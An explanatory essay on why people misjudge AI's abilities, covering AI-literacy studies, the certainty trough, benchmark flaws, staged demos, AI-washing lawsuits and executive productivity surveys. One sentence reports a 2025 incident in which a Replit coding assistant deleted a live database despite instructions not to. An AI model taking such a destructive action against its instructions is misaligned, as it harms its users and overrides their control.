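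In both sets of studies, people with more AI literacy thought more highly of what AI could do or of what they had done with it. The higher ratings for the seven tasks may well have been the accurate ones, since AI can write a news article. Tully and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with tests of any system, so their research can't show whether either group overestimated AI.

### Trials of training

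A better test of the assumption is to teach people about AI and see whether their judgement improves. The trials that come closest to this have mixed results. A short lesson in using GPT-4 didn't help the management consultants choose the right brand, but a short video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

Training can also correct one belief while distorting another. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with advice from an AI. Those who overrated their own ability relied on the AI too little. A tutorial helped them judge their ability more accurately, but the researchers suspect that it also led some people to believe wrongly that they were better than the AI.

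In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Some had worked without AI and some with it, and some of the AI users had received feedback intended to make them reflect on their own thinking. The feedback made no significant difference to the accuracy of their predictions. On average, all the groups underestimated their scores, by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a question, so the overestimate in the Aalto study doesn't hold for AI users in general. The law school problems in that study were hard, with people solving fewer than half of them without AI, and hard problems tend to make people overconfident.

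Workers may not want training if they already feel competent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, reports a survey of 2,037 working American adults for WalkMe, a software company. In it, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Half said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. WalkMe's chief executive argues that nobody signs up for a class in a skill they are sure they have mastered, but his company sells an alternative to such classes. The answers about confidence and first tries also don't conflict, since a confident user may expect to need several tries.

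Seeing AI's results may teach people more about its abilities than learning how it works. In the experiments with GPT-4.5 and with trivia questions, feedback on the AI's answers somewhat improved people's judgement. A course that explains neural networks doesn't provide this feedback, but workers can get it by recording which tasks an AI gets right.

### Why results look firmer from a distance

Sociologists of science have studied a similar question for decades: how a person's certainty about a result depends on how close they are to the work behind it. In the Physics Today interview *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins, a sociologist who followed the search for gravitational waves for more than 30 years, sums up his answer as "distance lends enchantment". Scientists in a laboratory know which measurements they threw away and how much skill it took to make the equipment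 work, while outsiders see only the finished result, which looks clean and certain.

Collins says that work seen from a distance can look decisively perfect or decisively wrong. His idea therefore predicts that outsiders will be too certain about AI, but not that they will be too optimistic, since they could be equally sure that a chatbot knows everything or that it is a fraud. Collins also doubts that teaching people more science will make them agree, because scientists know far more than the public and still disagree.

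In his 1990 book on nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that doubt about a technology is high among people who produce the knowledge, lowest among people who are committed to the technology but don't produce the knowledge themselves, and high again among outsiders who distrust it or prefer something else. On a graph of doubt against distance from the technology, the committed users are in the trough. His later chapter *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those ignorant of it to fear it.

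Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was one of the distant doubters. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), describes him as a long-time sceptic of missiles who made their accuracy an issue in his campaign. His doubts were political as well as technical, and the same could be true of some people who dismiss AI.

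MacKenzie wasn't writing about AI, but his three groups have rough equivalents there:

| Position | Missile guidance | AI | Expected doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the knowledge | Engineers who test the guidance systems | Researchers who train and test models | High |
| Committed, but doesn't produce it | Loyal supporters of the missile programme | Developers and managers who rely on models | Low |
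| Distant or opposed | Critics such as Goldwater | People who avoid or reject AI | High |

### Do technology workers fit the pattern?

Most technology workers use models that other people built. They see the code an agent writes but not the failed training runs or the tests in which the model did badly. If the certainty trough applies to AI, they would doubt AI less than the people who build it. The developers in METR's first trial seem to fit this pattern, as do METR's own staff.

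Other evidence fits MacKenzie's idea less well. The machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial were as wrong as the economists, although they were closer to the technology. Anthropic's staff also expect far more of AI by 2030 than the public does. That gap doesn't refute the idea, because MacKenzie was writing about doubt, and people can make high forecasts while being very unsure of them. An engineer might say that AI will probably do 75% of her work by 2030 but that anything from 20% to 95% is possible. A manager who says 50%, give or take five points, expects less and is much more certain.

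A survey could test this idea by asking model builders, heavy users and non-users to estimate how often a particular system will succeed at a set of tasks, giving both a single number and a range. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, heavy users will give the narrowest ranges. Running the system on those tasks would show whose ranges contain the actual success rate. The surveys by Anthropic and WalkMe can't answer this question, because Anthropic compared builders with the public but asked mainly about their expectations, and Lichtenberg doesn't report separate results for people who build AI.

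The trough may also be the wrong shape for AI. Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with, found it difficult to separate the people who produce knowledge about a climate model from those who use it, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. Both problems arise with AI. A developer who fine-tunes a model for her company is partly a builder and partly a user, and no laboratory can try every use of its models in advance. For example, outsiders discovered the 911 translation service's problems with Nepali.

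### Insiders who are both confident and alarmed

Some people who build AI are both very confident in its power and very frightened of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who works on making AI behave as its developers intend, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10%. Another Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. MacKenzie's pattern doesn't obviously explain these researchers, because as producers they should be full of doubt about the technology, yet they seem surer of its power than most of its users are.

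Part of the answer may be that AI researchers can be confident that models will become extremely capable while being very unsure that anyone will be able to control them. Similarly, a missile engineer could be unsure whether a warhead would land within a mile of its target but certain that it would destroy whatever it hit. The researchers' doubt about control is the kind MacKenzie would expect from people close to the work.

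These researchers can fear AI and still overestimate it. They are afraid because they expect it to become very powerful, and that expectation could be too high. According to Axios, they spend their workdays with rapidly improving models and their evenings with other people who are just as absorbed in the subject. Friends who share their expectation are unlikely to correct it.

People at the AI laboratories may also have better evidence than anyone else. According to Axios, the laboratories see new models early and have training data on future models months in advance. MacKenzie's groups, by contrast, all judged the same missiles.

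## What benchmark scores and demonstrations leave out

People who follow AI closely often read a new model's benchmark scores before they use the model, and even accurate scores can mislead them. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives models tasks from 44 occupations and asks experts to compare each result with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of these tasks in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model matched the professional on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Someone who saw only one of these figures might think AI could do most office work or almost none, depending on which one they saw.

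To conclude from a score of 71% that "AI could do about 70% of my work", a reader has to assume that the test's tasks resemble their work, that their work comes with complete instructions, that they will use the model as the testers did, that the model had not already seen the answers, and that their employer will accept whatever the test accepts. Each of these assumptions has been wrong in documented cases.

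### Tasks that someone can score

Benchmark designers leave out work that they can't score, even when they try hard to represent real work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started their *Remote Labor Index* from the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They dropped physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's position in search results) and work that judges couldn't easily examine in a web browser (such as back-end web programming). That left 43 categories, and the final projects cover 23. The researchers also excluded projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that AI can tutor or manage projects.

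METR notes that benchmarks may mainly cover tasks that are cheap to evaluate. These are often the verifiable tasks that AI is already best at.

### Complete instructions

A GDPval task comes with all the information the AI needs, except what the AI is expected to find on the web. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to give a customer a quote, and the AI receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. At a real company, the account manager might first have to find out which of three price lists is current and whether this customer usually gets a discount.

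In their report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the AI one fixed set of instructions and grade one set of results, so the AI can't ask what the client meant or show a draft halfway through. They expect AI that scores highly to change how people do these jobs without fully automating them, because someone still has to define the tasks and check the results. Missing context about the client's company matters less for the Remote Labor Index, since freelancers normally know little about the company anyway.

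### The best of several settings

Most models can use more or less computation on a question, and testers can connect them to different tools. Developers usually publish the score from a strong setting. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows each model at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted.

High-effort settings are slow and expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests, with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach that score. A programmer who wants an answer in ten seconds would use the same model at a lower-effort setting, which might score much lower.

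Choosing the best setting also favours lucky results. Suppose a company tries ten settings on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with all of them. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 58% on average. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of tools and put the better result, 1.7%, in their main table and the other, 0.8%, in an appendix. The difference is about two projects, so it could easily be luck.

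### Questions whose answers are public

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The projects' developers had already solved them, and anyone can read the solutions online, so a model may have seen a solution during training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the benchmark no longer provides useful information about progress in software development, because of this contamination and flaws in the benchmark's design.

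Suppose a model remembers the solutions to 30% of a benchmark's problems and can solve half of the rest. It will score 65% (30% + half of 70%), but a company that gives it new bugs should expect it to fix about 50%. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of inflated scores by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private and blocking websites that show some of the finished work.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

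SWE-bench Verified grades solutions by running automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code before deciding whether to accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two standards.

METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 265 solutions that had passed the tests, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had previously accepted. They didn't know which solutions were which. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the acceptance rates for the AI solutions by 68%.

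For example, if 60 of a model's 100 solutions passed the tests and maintainers accepted 25, its adjusted rate would be 37% (25% ÷ 68%). Across the five models, the adjusted rate averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automated test score. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Many rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but some solutions broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

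METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions would have solved many of the style problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed.

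These results help explain why so many experts wrongly predicted that AI would speed up the developers in METR's first trial. The developers' code had to meet a maintainer's standards, but the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the prediction was a natural one.

### What an average leaves out

A benchmark score is usually an average from a single attempt at each task. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both will score about 60%. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

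Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents by running each task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent in the example scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. In their experiment, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

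Most agents coped well when researchers made tools fail at random. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A benchmark normally uses only one wording of each instruction, so its score doesn't measure this weakness.

An average also counts all failures equally. In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Most benchmarks would lower an agent's score no more for that than for a formatting mistake. When Rabanser and colleagues counted broken rules in simulated customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare, but a shop with thousands of customers would still have to plan for them.

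### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers, along with the client's brief and any files the freelancer had received. They added some high-quality work they found online, with its creators' permission. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements, logos and data charts. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project (median 11.5) and charged an average of $633 (median $200).

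For each project, three human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, about six, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at sound editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

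The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. Judges also spent an average of only 11 minutes per decision, which might not be enough to find a hidden fault. As a precaution, the researchers checked every AI deliverable that the judges had accepted.

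The best score has risen very quickly since then:

| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the same conditions and reached only 8.3%, so most of the increase to 41.3% must come from better models. In Anthropic's November table, the other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

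In 2025, agents scored much higher on some other benchmarks than on this one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automated tests on 63 of the 95 coding problems in METR's sample (66%), but completed only 2.1% of the freelance projects. Someone who took the coding score as a measure of AI's general ability at computer work would have greatly overestimated that ability.

A person who still quotes the 2.5% figure underestimates AI, because the best model now completes about 16 times as many of the projects, an increase that took 13 months. The index is also a poor guide to office work, because it consists mostly of visual and audio projects, which are among AI's weaker areas. A lawyer who read in 2025 that AI fails 97% of "remote work" might have been surprised by how well it drafted a contract.

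The best model, at 41.3%, still fails most of the projects, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Cost also matters. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 15.8%), more than the average freelancer charged. The true cost was lower because many attempts must have ended below the limit, and it will fall as models improve.

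Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### When an AI marks the work

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI could do it. The center adjusted an AI judge until its results matched the human judges' on four older models, then used the same judge on two newer ones. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the AI judge accepted 18.8% and the human judges 8.3%.

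For example, the client in one of GPT-5.5's projects wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface detail. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and AI agents still struggle to use 3D software. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them, but it was a poor guide to how much of their work a client would accept.

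### How demonstrations select successes

Benchmarks count failures, but a company demonstrating a product chooses what to show and has little reason to include failed attempts. As of October 2025, the best agent had finished about six of the 240 freelance projects to a professional standard. A company could have made an impressive, unedited film of those six, and viewers would have had no way of knowing about the rest.

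The lists of achievements in product announcements are excellent evidence of capability but weak evidence of reliability, because they also leave out the number of attempts. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, designed three electronic devices that worked, answered two unsolved questions about black holes, and took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

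Some demonstrations go further and misrepresent what happened. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch someone draw a duck and play rock, paper, scissors while replying quickly and aloud. The video's description said that Google had shortened the replies and the waiting time. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video from still images and typed prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, it had shown the model pictures of the hand gestures and hinted that it was a game.

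Gemini could recognise the game from the pictures and the hint. Viewers had good reason to believe that it could also follow live video, work out what was happening without a hint and hold a spoken conversation about it, abilities the demonstration hadn't tested. Many people who saw the video probably never heard about the correction. Later models can hold conversations about live video, so the belief became roughly true, but people who acted on it in 2023 would have been disappointed.

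### When tests make AI look worse

Tests can also make AI look less able than it is. The first runs of the Remote Labor Index limited agents to one hour on projects that had taken professionals 29 hours on average. Agents work faster than people, but they can still run out of time while producing a long animation. Brand and Burnham thought at the time that the early scores probably understated what the models could do.

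Faulty marking can also lower a score. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct code that follows the instructions, because it doesn't match details the instructions never mentioned. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from their customer-service benchmark, the accuracy of the models they tested rose significantly.

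Other tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions, so errors in the benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score had reached 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. The narrower of OpenAI's two reviews found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. It is unclear how many of those solutions were good. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

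The right score sometimes depends on what the reader wants to know. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, and in tests by Vals AI it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The refusals should matter to a biologist choosing a tool, but they don't show what the model could do without its safeguards.

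Pass-or-fail marking also gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey of American workers, people used only 6% of AI outputs without changes, but two-thirds needed at most minor edits. The Remote Labor Index would count a floor plan with one wrong measurement as a failure, although an architect who corrected it in five minutes might have saved several hours.

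## How investment and executive incentives raise estimates

The companies that publish benchmark results from the best settings and film the successful demonstrations usually have money at stake, and many critics of the AI industry think this explains much of the overestimation. They argue that investors have committed large sums because of what they expect AI to do. In their view, founders, employees with shares and executives who have promised savings all gain when other people expect a lot from AI, so they make generous claims. Customers, workers and the public hear those claims and come to believe that AI can do more than it can.

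Every step in this argument has to hold, and the evidence gets weaker towards the end.

### How much money depends on AI

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it earned revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. It made a profit of $65.3 billion and expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At the October quarter's rate, its customers would spend about $430 billion a year on its data-centre equipment, and they also have to pay for buildings and electricity.

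It's harder to say how much of this spending depends on abilities AI doesn't have yet. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years. It has to earn at least $20 billion a year from them to get its money back. If customers already pay $8 billion a year for services that run on those chips, the company needs another $12 billion a year, which could come from better models or from more people paying for what today's models do.

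Some investors also worry about circular deals, such as a chip maker investing in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. In October 2026 the enforcement chief of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters didn't name any company or connect a particular deal to the inquiry.

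### Who gains from high expectations

A founder who needs $50 million must sell 10% of a company that investors value at $500 million, but only 5% if they value it at $1 billion. She keeps more of the company if investors think highly of its technology.

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former employees of OpenAI sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. An engineer who holds $2 million of shares gains $400,000 if higher expectations raise the price by 20%.

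Executives at ordinary companies have a different reason to be optimistic. A chief executive who has told the board that AI will cut costs by a tenth will find it awkward to report a year later that it hasn't. Her managers know this, and they are more likely to get a budget for their next AI project if the current one seems to be working.

Some incentives also favor accuracy. An investor who overestimates a company's technology loses money, and an engineer whose savings are in her employer's shares has good reason to find out whether its models are improving. A company that promises too much may face angry customers and lawsuits.

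A financial interest gives people a reason to claim that AI is highly capable, which isn't the same as a reason to believe it. A founder who knowingly exaggerates her product's abilities isn't overestimating them, though people who believe her may be.

### What companies claimed and what was true

The clearest evidence that companies exaggerate comes from legal cases about AI washing, which means overstating the AI in a product or business to attract customers or investors. American authorities have brought such cases against companies of several kinds:

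| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities say was true |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It didn't have the AI it described |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false |
| Nate (2025) | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Workers in a call centre made the purchases by hand |
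| Air AI (2025–26) | Its AI could replace human customer service staff, and buyers would make large sums | It misrepresented how well the service worked and how much buyers would earn |
| Cox Media Group (2026) | Its AI listened to conversations near smart devices to target advertising | It used no voice data and resold email lists |

The first two companies are investment advisers. The SEC (2024) fined them a total of $400,000, and they settled without admitting or denying its findings.

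The company Nate marketed a shopping app as able to buy an item from any online shop with a single tap. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the founder raised more than $40 million, partly by telling investors that the AI needed human help only in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that he knew the AI completed effectively 0% of purchases by itself, and that he restricted access to the dashboard that displayed this rate. He had hired data scientists to build the technology, but it never worked consistently. These are allegations from an April 2025 indictment, not court findings.

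The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, brought the other two cases. In its complaint against Air AI, the FTC (2025) objected to the claims about replacing staff and to promises that buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. Air AI settled in March 2026 for $18 million, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 because the company and its operators couldn't pay. In May, Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay $930,000 to settle the FTC's charges about the listening service.

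These cases are good evidence that companies exaggerate, but most of them concern whether a company had a particular AI system at all. The small businesses that paid Cox for its listening service were wrong about Cox, but they may have been right about AI, since software that recognises speech and picks out a conversation about buying a car is plausible. Other recent cases have even less to do with what AI can do. Prosecutors accuse the former leaders of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training and education, of inventing at least 90% of its $421 million revenue for 2023, according to Carrier Management (2026). Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports that the SEC has sued the operators of a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. The SEC says they took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors and that the AI's trading signals never existed.

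Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, describes milder exaggerations that the advertising industry's own watchdog keeps finding. Some companies advertise unreleased features, and some show demonstrations that imply a performance the product can't reach consistently. Others base productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements. A company that relies on impressions may be honest, because users can misjudge how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

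Fortune (2026) reports that investors filed 51 AI-related class actions in the US in five years, and that a significant majority alleged that a company had overstated its AI. Many of the newer disputes are about whether the AI does much for the business, not whether it exists.

These cases can't be used to estimate how common exaggeration is. Even the number of cases is uncertain. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026, while Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, presumably because the two law firms count different things. Both counts are tiny compared with the number of companies that advertise AI. Regulators also choose cases they expect to win, which are likely to be the most blatant.

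### Do people believe the claims?

News coverage of AI and the economy has grown enormously since 2022, so most people have probably heard some optimistic claims, but they may not have believed them. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, the American public expected far less of AI by 2030 than Anthropic's staff did. If the public had accepted what AI companies say, its expectations would be close to those of the companies' staff.

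The claims could still have raised the public's expectations, which might have been even lower if no AI company had advertised. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who had heard the claims with similar people who hadn't, and these surveys can't do that.

Workers don't seem to adopt their employers' expectations. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports that American executives expected AI to raise their companies' productivity by 2.3% over the next three years, while American employees who were asked the same questions expected 0.9%. If investment and incentives cause overestimation inside companies, they may do so mostly among the executives who have those incentives.

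### How much time executives and workers say they save

Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) provides the best-known evidence that executives overestimate AI. It surveyed 5,000 office workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, the UK and Canada. According to SmarterX, 40% of executives said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, while 40% of staff without management duties said it saved them no time. Executives also tended to say that their company had a clear AI strategy and that its staff used AI widely, but other staff disagreed.

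The company Section sells AI training and benchmarking to other companies, so it gains if executives decide that their staff use AI badly. Critics see the same kind of incentive in other AI companies, though it doesn't make Section's numbers false.

Both groups could be telling the truth, because they do different work. An executive may spend much of the week reading reports and drafting messages, which AI does well, while a claims handler may spend it in software that no chatbot can use. Executives may also have better tools.

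Eight hours is a lot to save, though, given that senior executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 7% used it for more than five. To save eight hours with 1.5 hours of use, an executive must finish 9.5 hours of work in that time, more than six times as fast as before. This is possible if AI summarises a long report that she would otherwise have read in full, but many executives would only have skimmed it. The samples differ, and more than 40% of Section's executives might be heavy users, but some of them probably counted work they would never have done.

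A later survey, Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026), found a smaller gap. Among 8,989 regular users of AI, 60% of leaders and 42% of frontline office staff said they saved at least eight hours a week. The survey left out people who rarely use AI and so can't save much time with it, which probably explains part of the difference from Section's results. BCG also sells advice on AI. Neither survey measured anyone's time, so neither can show whether the executives were wrong.

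### Small gains so far, larger ones expected

*Firm Data on AI* is better evidence about executives because the companies that took part are more representative and central banks ran most of the surveys. Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries answered between November 2025 and January 2026. They estimated how much AI had changed their own company's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, and how much it would do so over the next three:

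| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.24–0.29% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 0.24–0.29% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 0.24–0.29% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| All four | 0.29% | 1.4% |

About 69% of the companies surveyed used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to productivity so far. As a group, the executives expected AI to raise productivity nearly five times as much over the next three years as it had over the last three.

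The averages combine very different expectations. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 60% expected no change, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. The gains add up to about 1.5% (0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5%), and the few executives who expected losses bring the average down to 1.4%. An executive who expects AI to double sales per employee counts as 7.5%, so the true average could be much higher.

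Yotzov and colleagues describe these executives' year-ahead forecasts of their own companies' sales and employment as accurate. The companies that expect to grow fastest usually do. But in one set of the data, a company that expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than another grew only about 5 points more on average. If executives exaggerate the effects of AI in the same way, those who expect the largest gains will have overestimated the most. The researchers can't check the AI forecasts until about the end of 2028.

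The small gains so far are consistent with experiments in which AI helped a lot, because most people use AI for only a small part of the week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found gains of 15% to 30% in most experiments at real workplaces. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If they got 25% more done in those hours, their total output would rise by about 1.1%. Some of the time saved will go into longer breaks or better reports instead of more sales, and use was lower in earlier years, so a reported gain of about 0.3% is not surprising. A manager who read about the 25% gain and expected it for the whole company would overestimate AI's effect by a factor of more than 20, even though the experiment was accurate.

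American employees reported somewhat larger effects from AI over the past three years than executives did. Section's survey found the opposite, although the questions were different. Executives may think that AI saves them a great deal of time personally and still see no sign of it in their company's accounts.

### A bank that reversed its cuts

Wrong estimates matter most when executives act on them. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that an AI system it had introduced to answer phone calls had reduced calls to its staff by about 2,000 a week. The workers' union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision, saying that it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether it needed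 the jobs.

The AI may have worked as well as the bank thought. The bank's mistake was partly about demand, which is easy to confuse with overestimating the AI. If the AI handles 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more, the bank needs more staff than before.

Forty-five jobs is also very few for a bank with about 50,000 employees. Reversals like this make news, while companies that cut staff and cope well have little reason to publicize it. So although the case shows how an executive's estimate can go wrong, we can't infer from it how often that happens.

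### Expert systems and ".com" names

AI had an earlier investment boom in the 1980s, based on expert systems. These programs apply if-then rules that engineers write after interviewing specialists. The most famous, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each customer needed. By 1986 the company estimated that XCON saved it about $40 million a year. Other companies wanted their own, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Soon afterwards many of its companies failed.

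Two different mistakes contributed to the collapse, and the first was an overestimate of capability. Many managers took XCON as evidence that engineers could write down the rules for other expert work too. XCON's task, working out which parts fit together, was unusually suitable for this approach because there was a right answer and the company already knew it. A doctor often can't say how she recognised an illness, and expert systems failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. Even XCON was expensive to maintain, since engineers had to change a large share of its thousands of rules every year.

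Lisp machines, special computers for running AI programs, did what buyers expected. But around 1987 ordinary computers became fast enough to run the same programs for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines disappeared, so an investor could have judged the technology correctly and still lost everything.

Not all insiders were optimistic. Although they had a professional interest in AI's success, the researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned attendees at the field's main American conference in 1984 that enthusiasm had got out of control and that disappointment would follow.

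In the second episode, investors reacted to company names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-style names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Companies with little or no internet business gained about as much as the others. A later study by Cooper, Rau and others found that companies also gained when they removed ".com" from their names after the crash.

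The study didn't measure investors' beliefs, so it doesn't prove that they overestimated the internet. Some buyers may have known that a company's business hadn't changed and expected to sell the shares to someone else at a higher price. The study does help explain why a company would want to attach a fashionable label to itself, as Delphia did with AI.

### Why high spending doesn't prove overestimation

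Investors can reasonably pay a lot for something that will probably fail. Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of building a system that makes it worth $200 billion and a 90% chance of ending up worth nothing. Its expected value is $20 billion, so an investor who buys shares at a $10 billion valuation is getting a bargain, even though she thinks the company will probably fail.

Another investor, who thinks the chance of success is 60%, would happily pay the same price. He greatly overestimates the company and the first investor doesn't, but an observer who sees only the money can't tell which of them is overestimating it. If the company fails, that doesn't prove the first investor wrong, since she expected it to fail.

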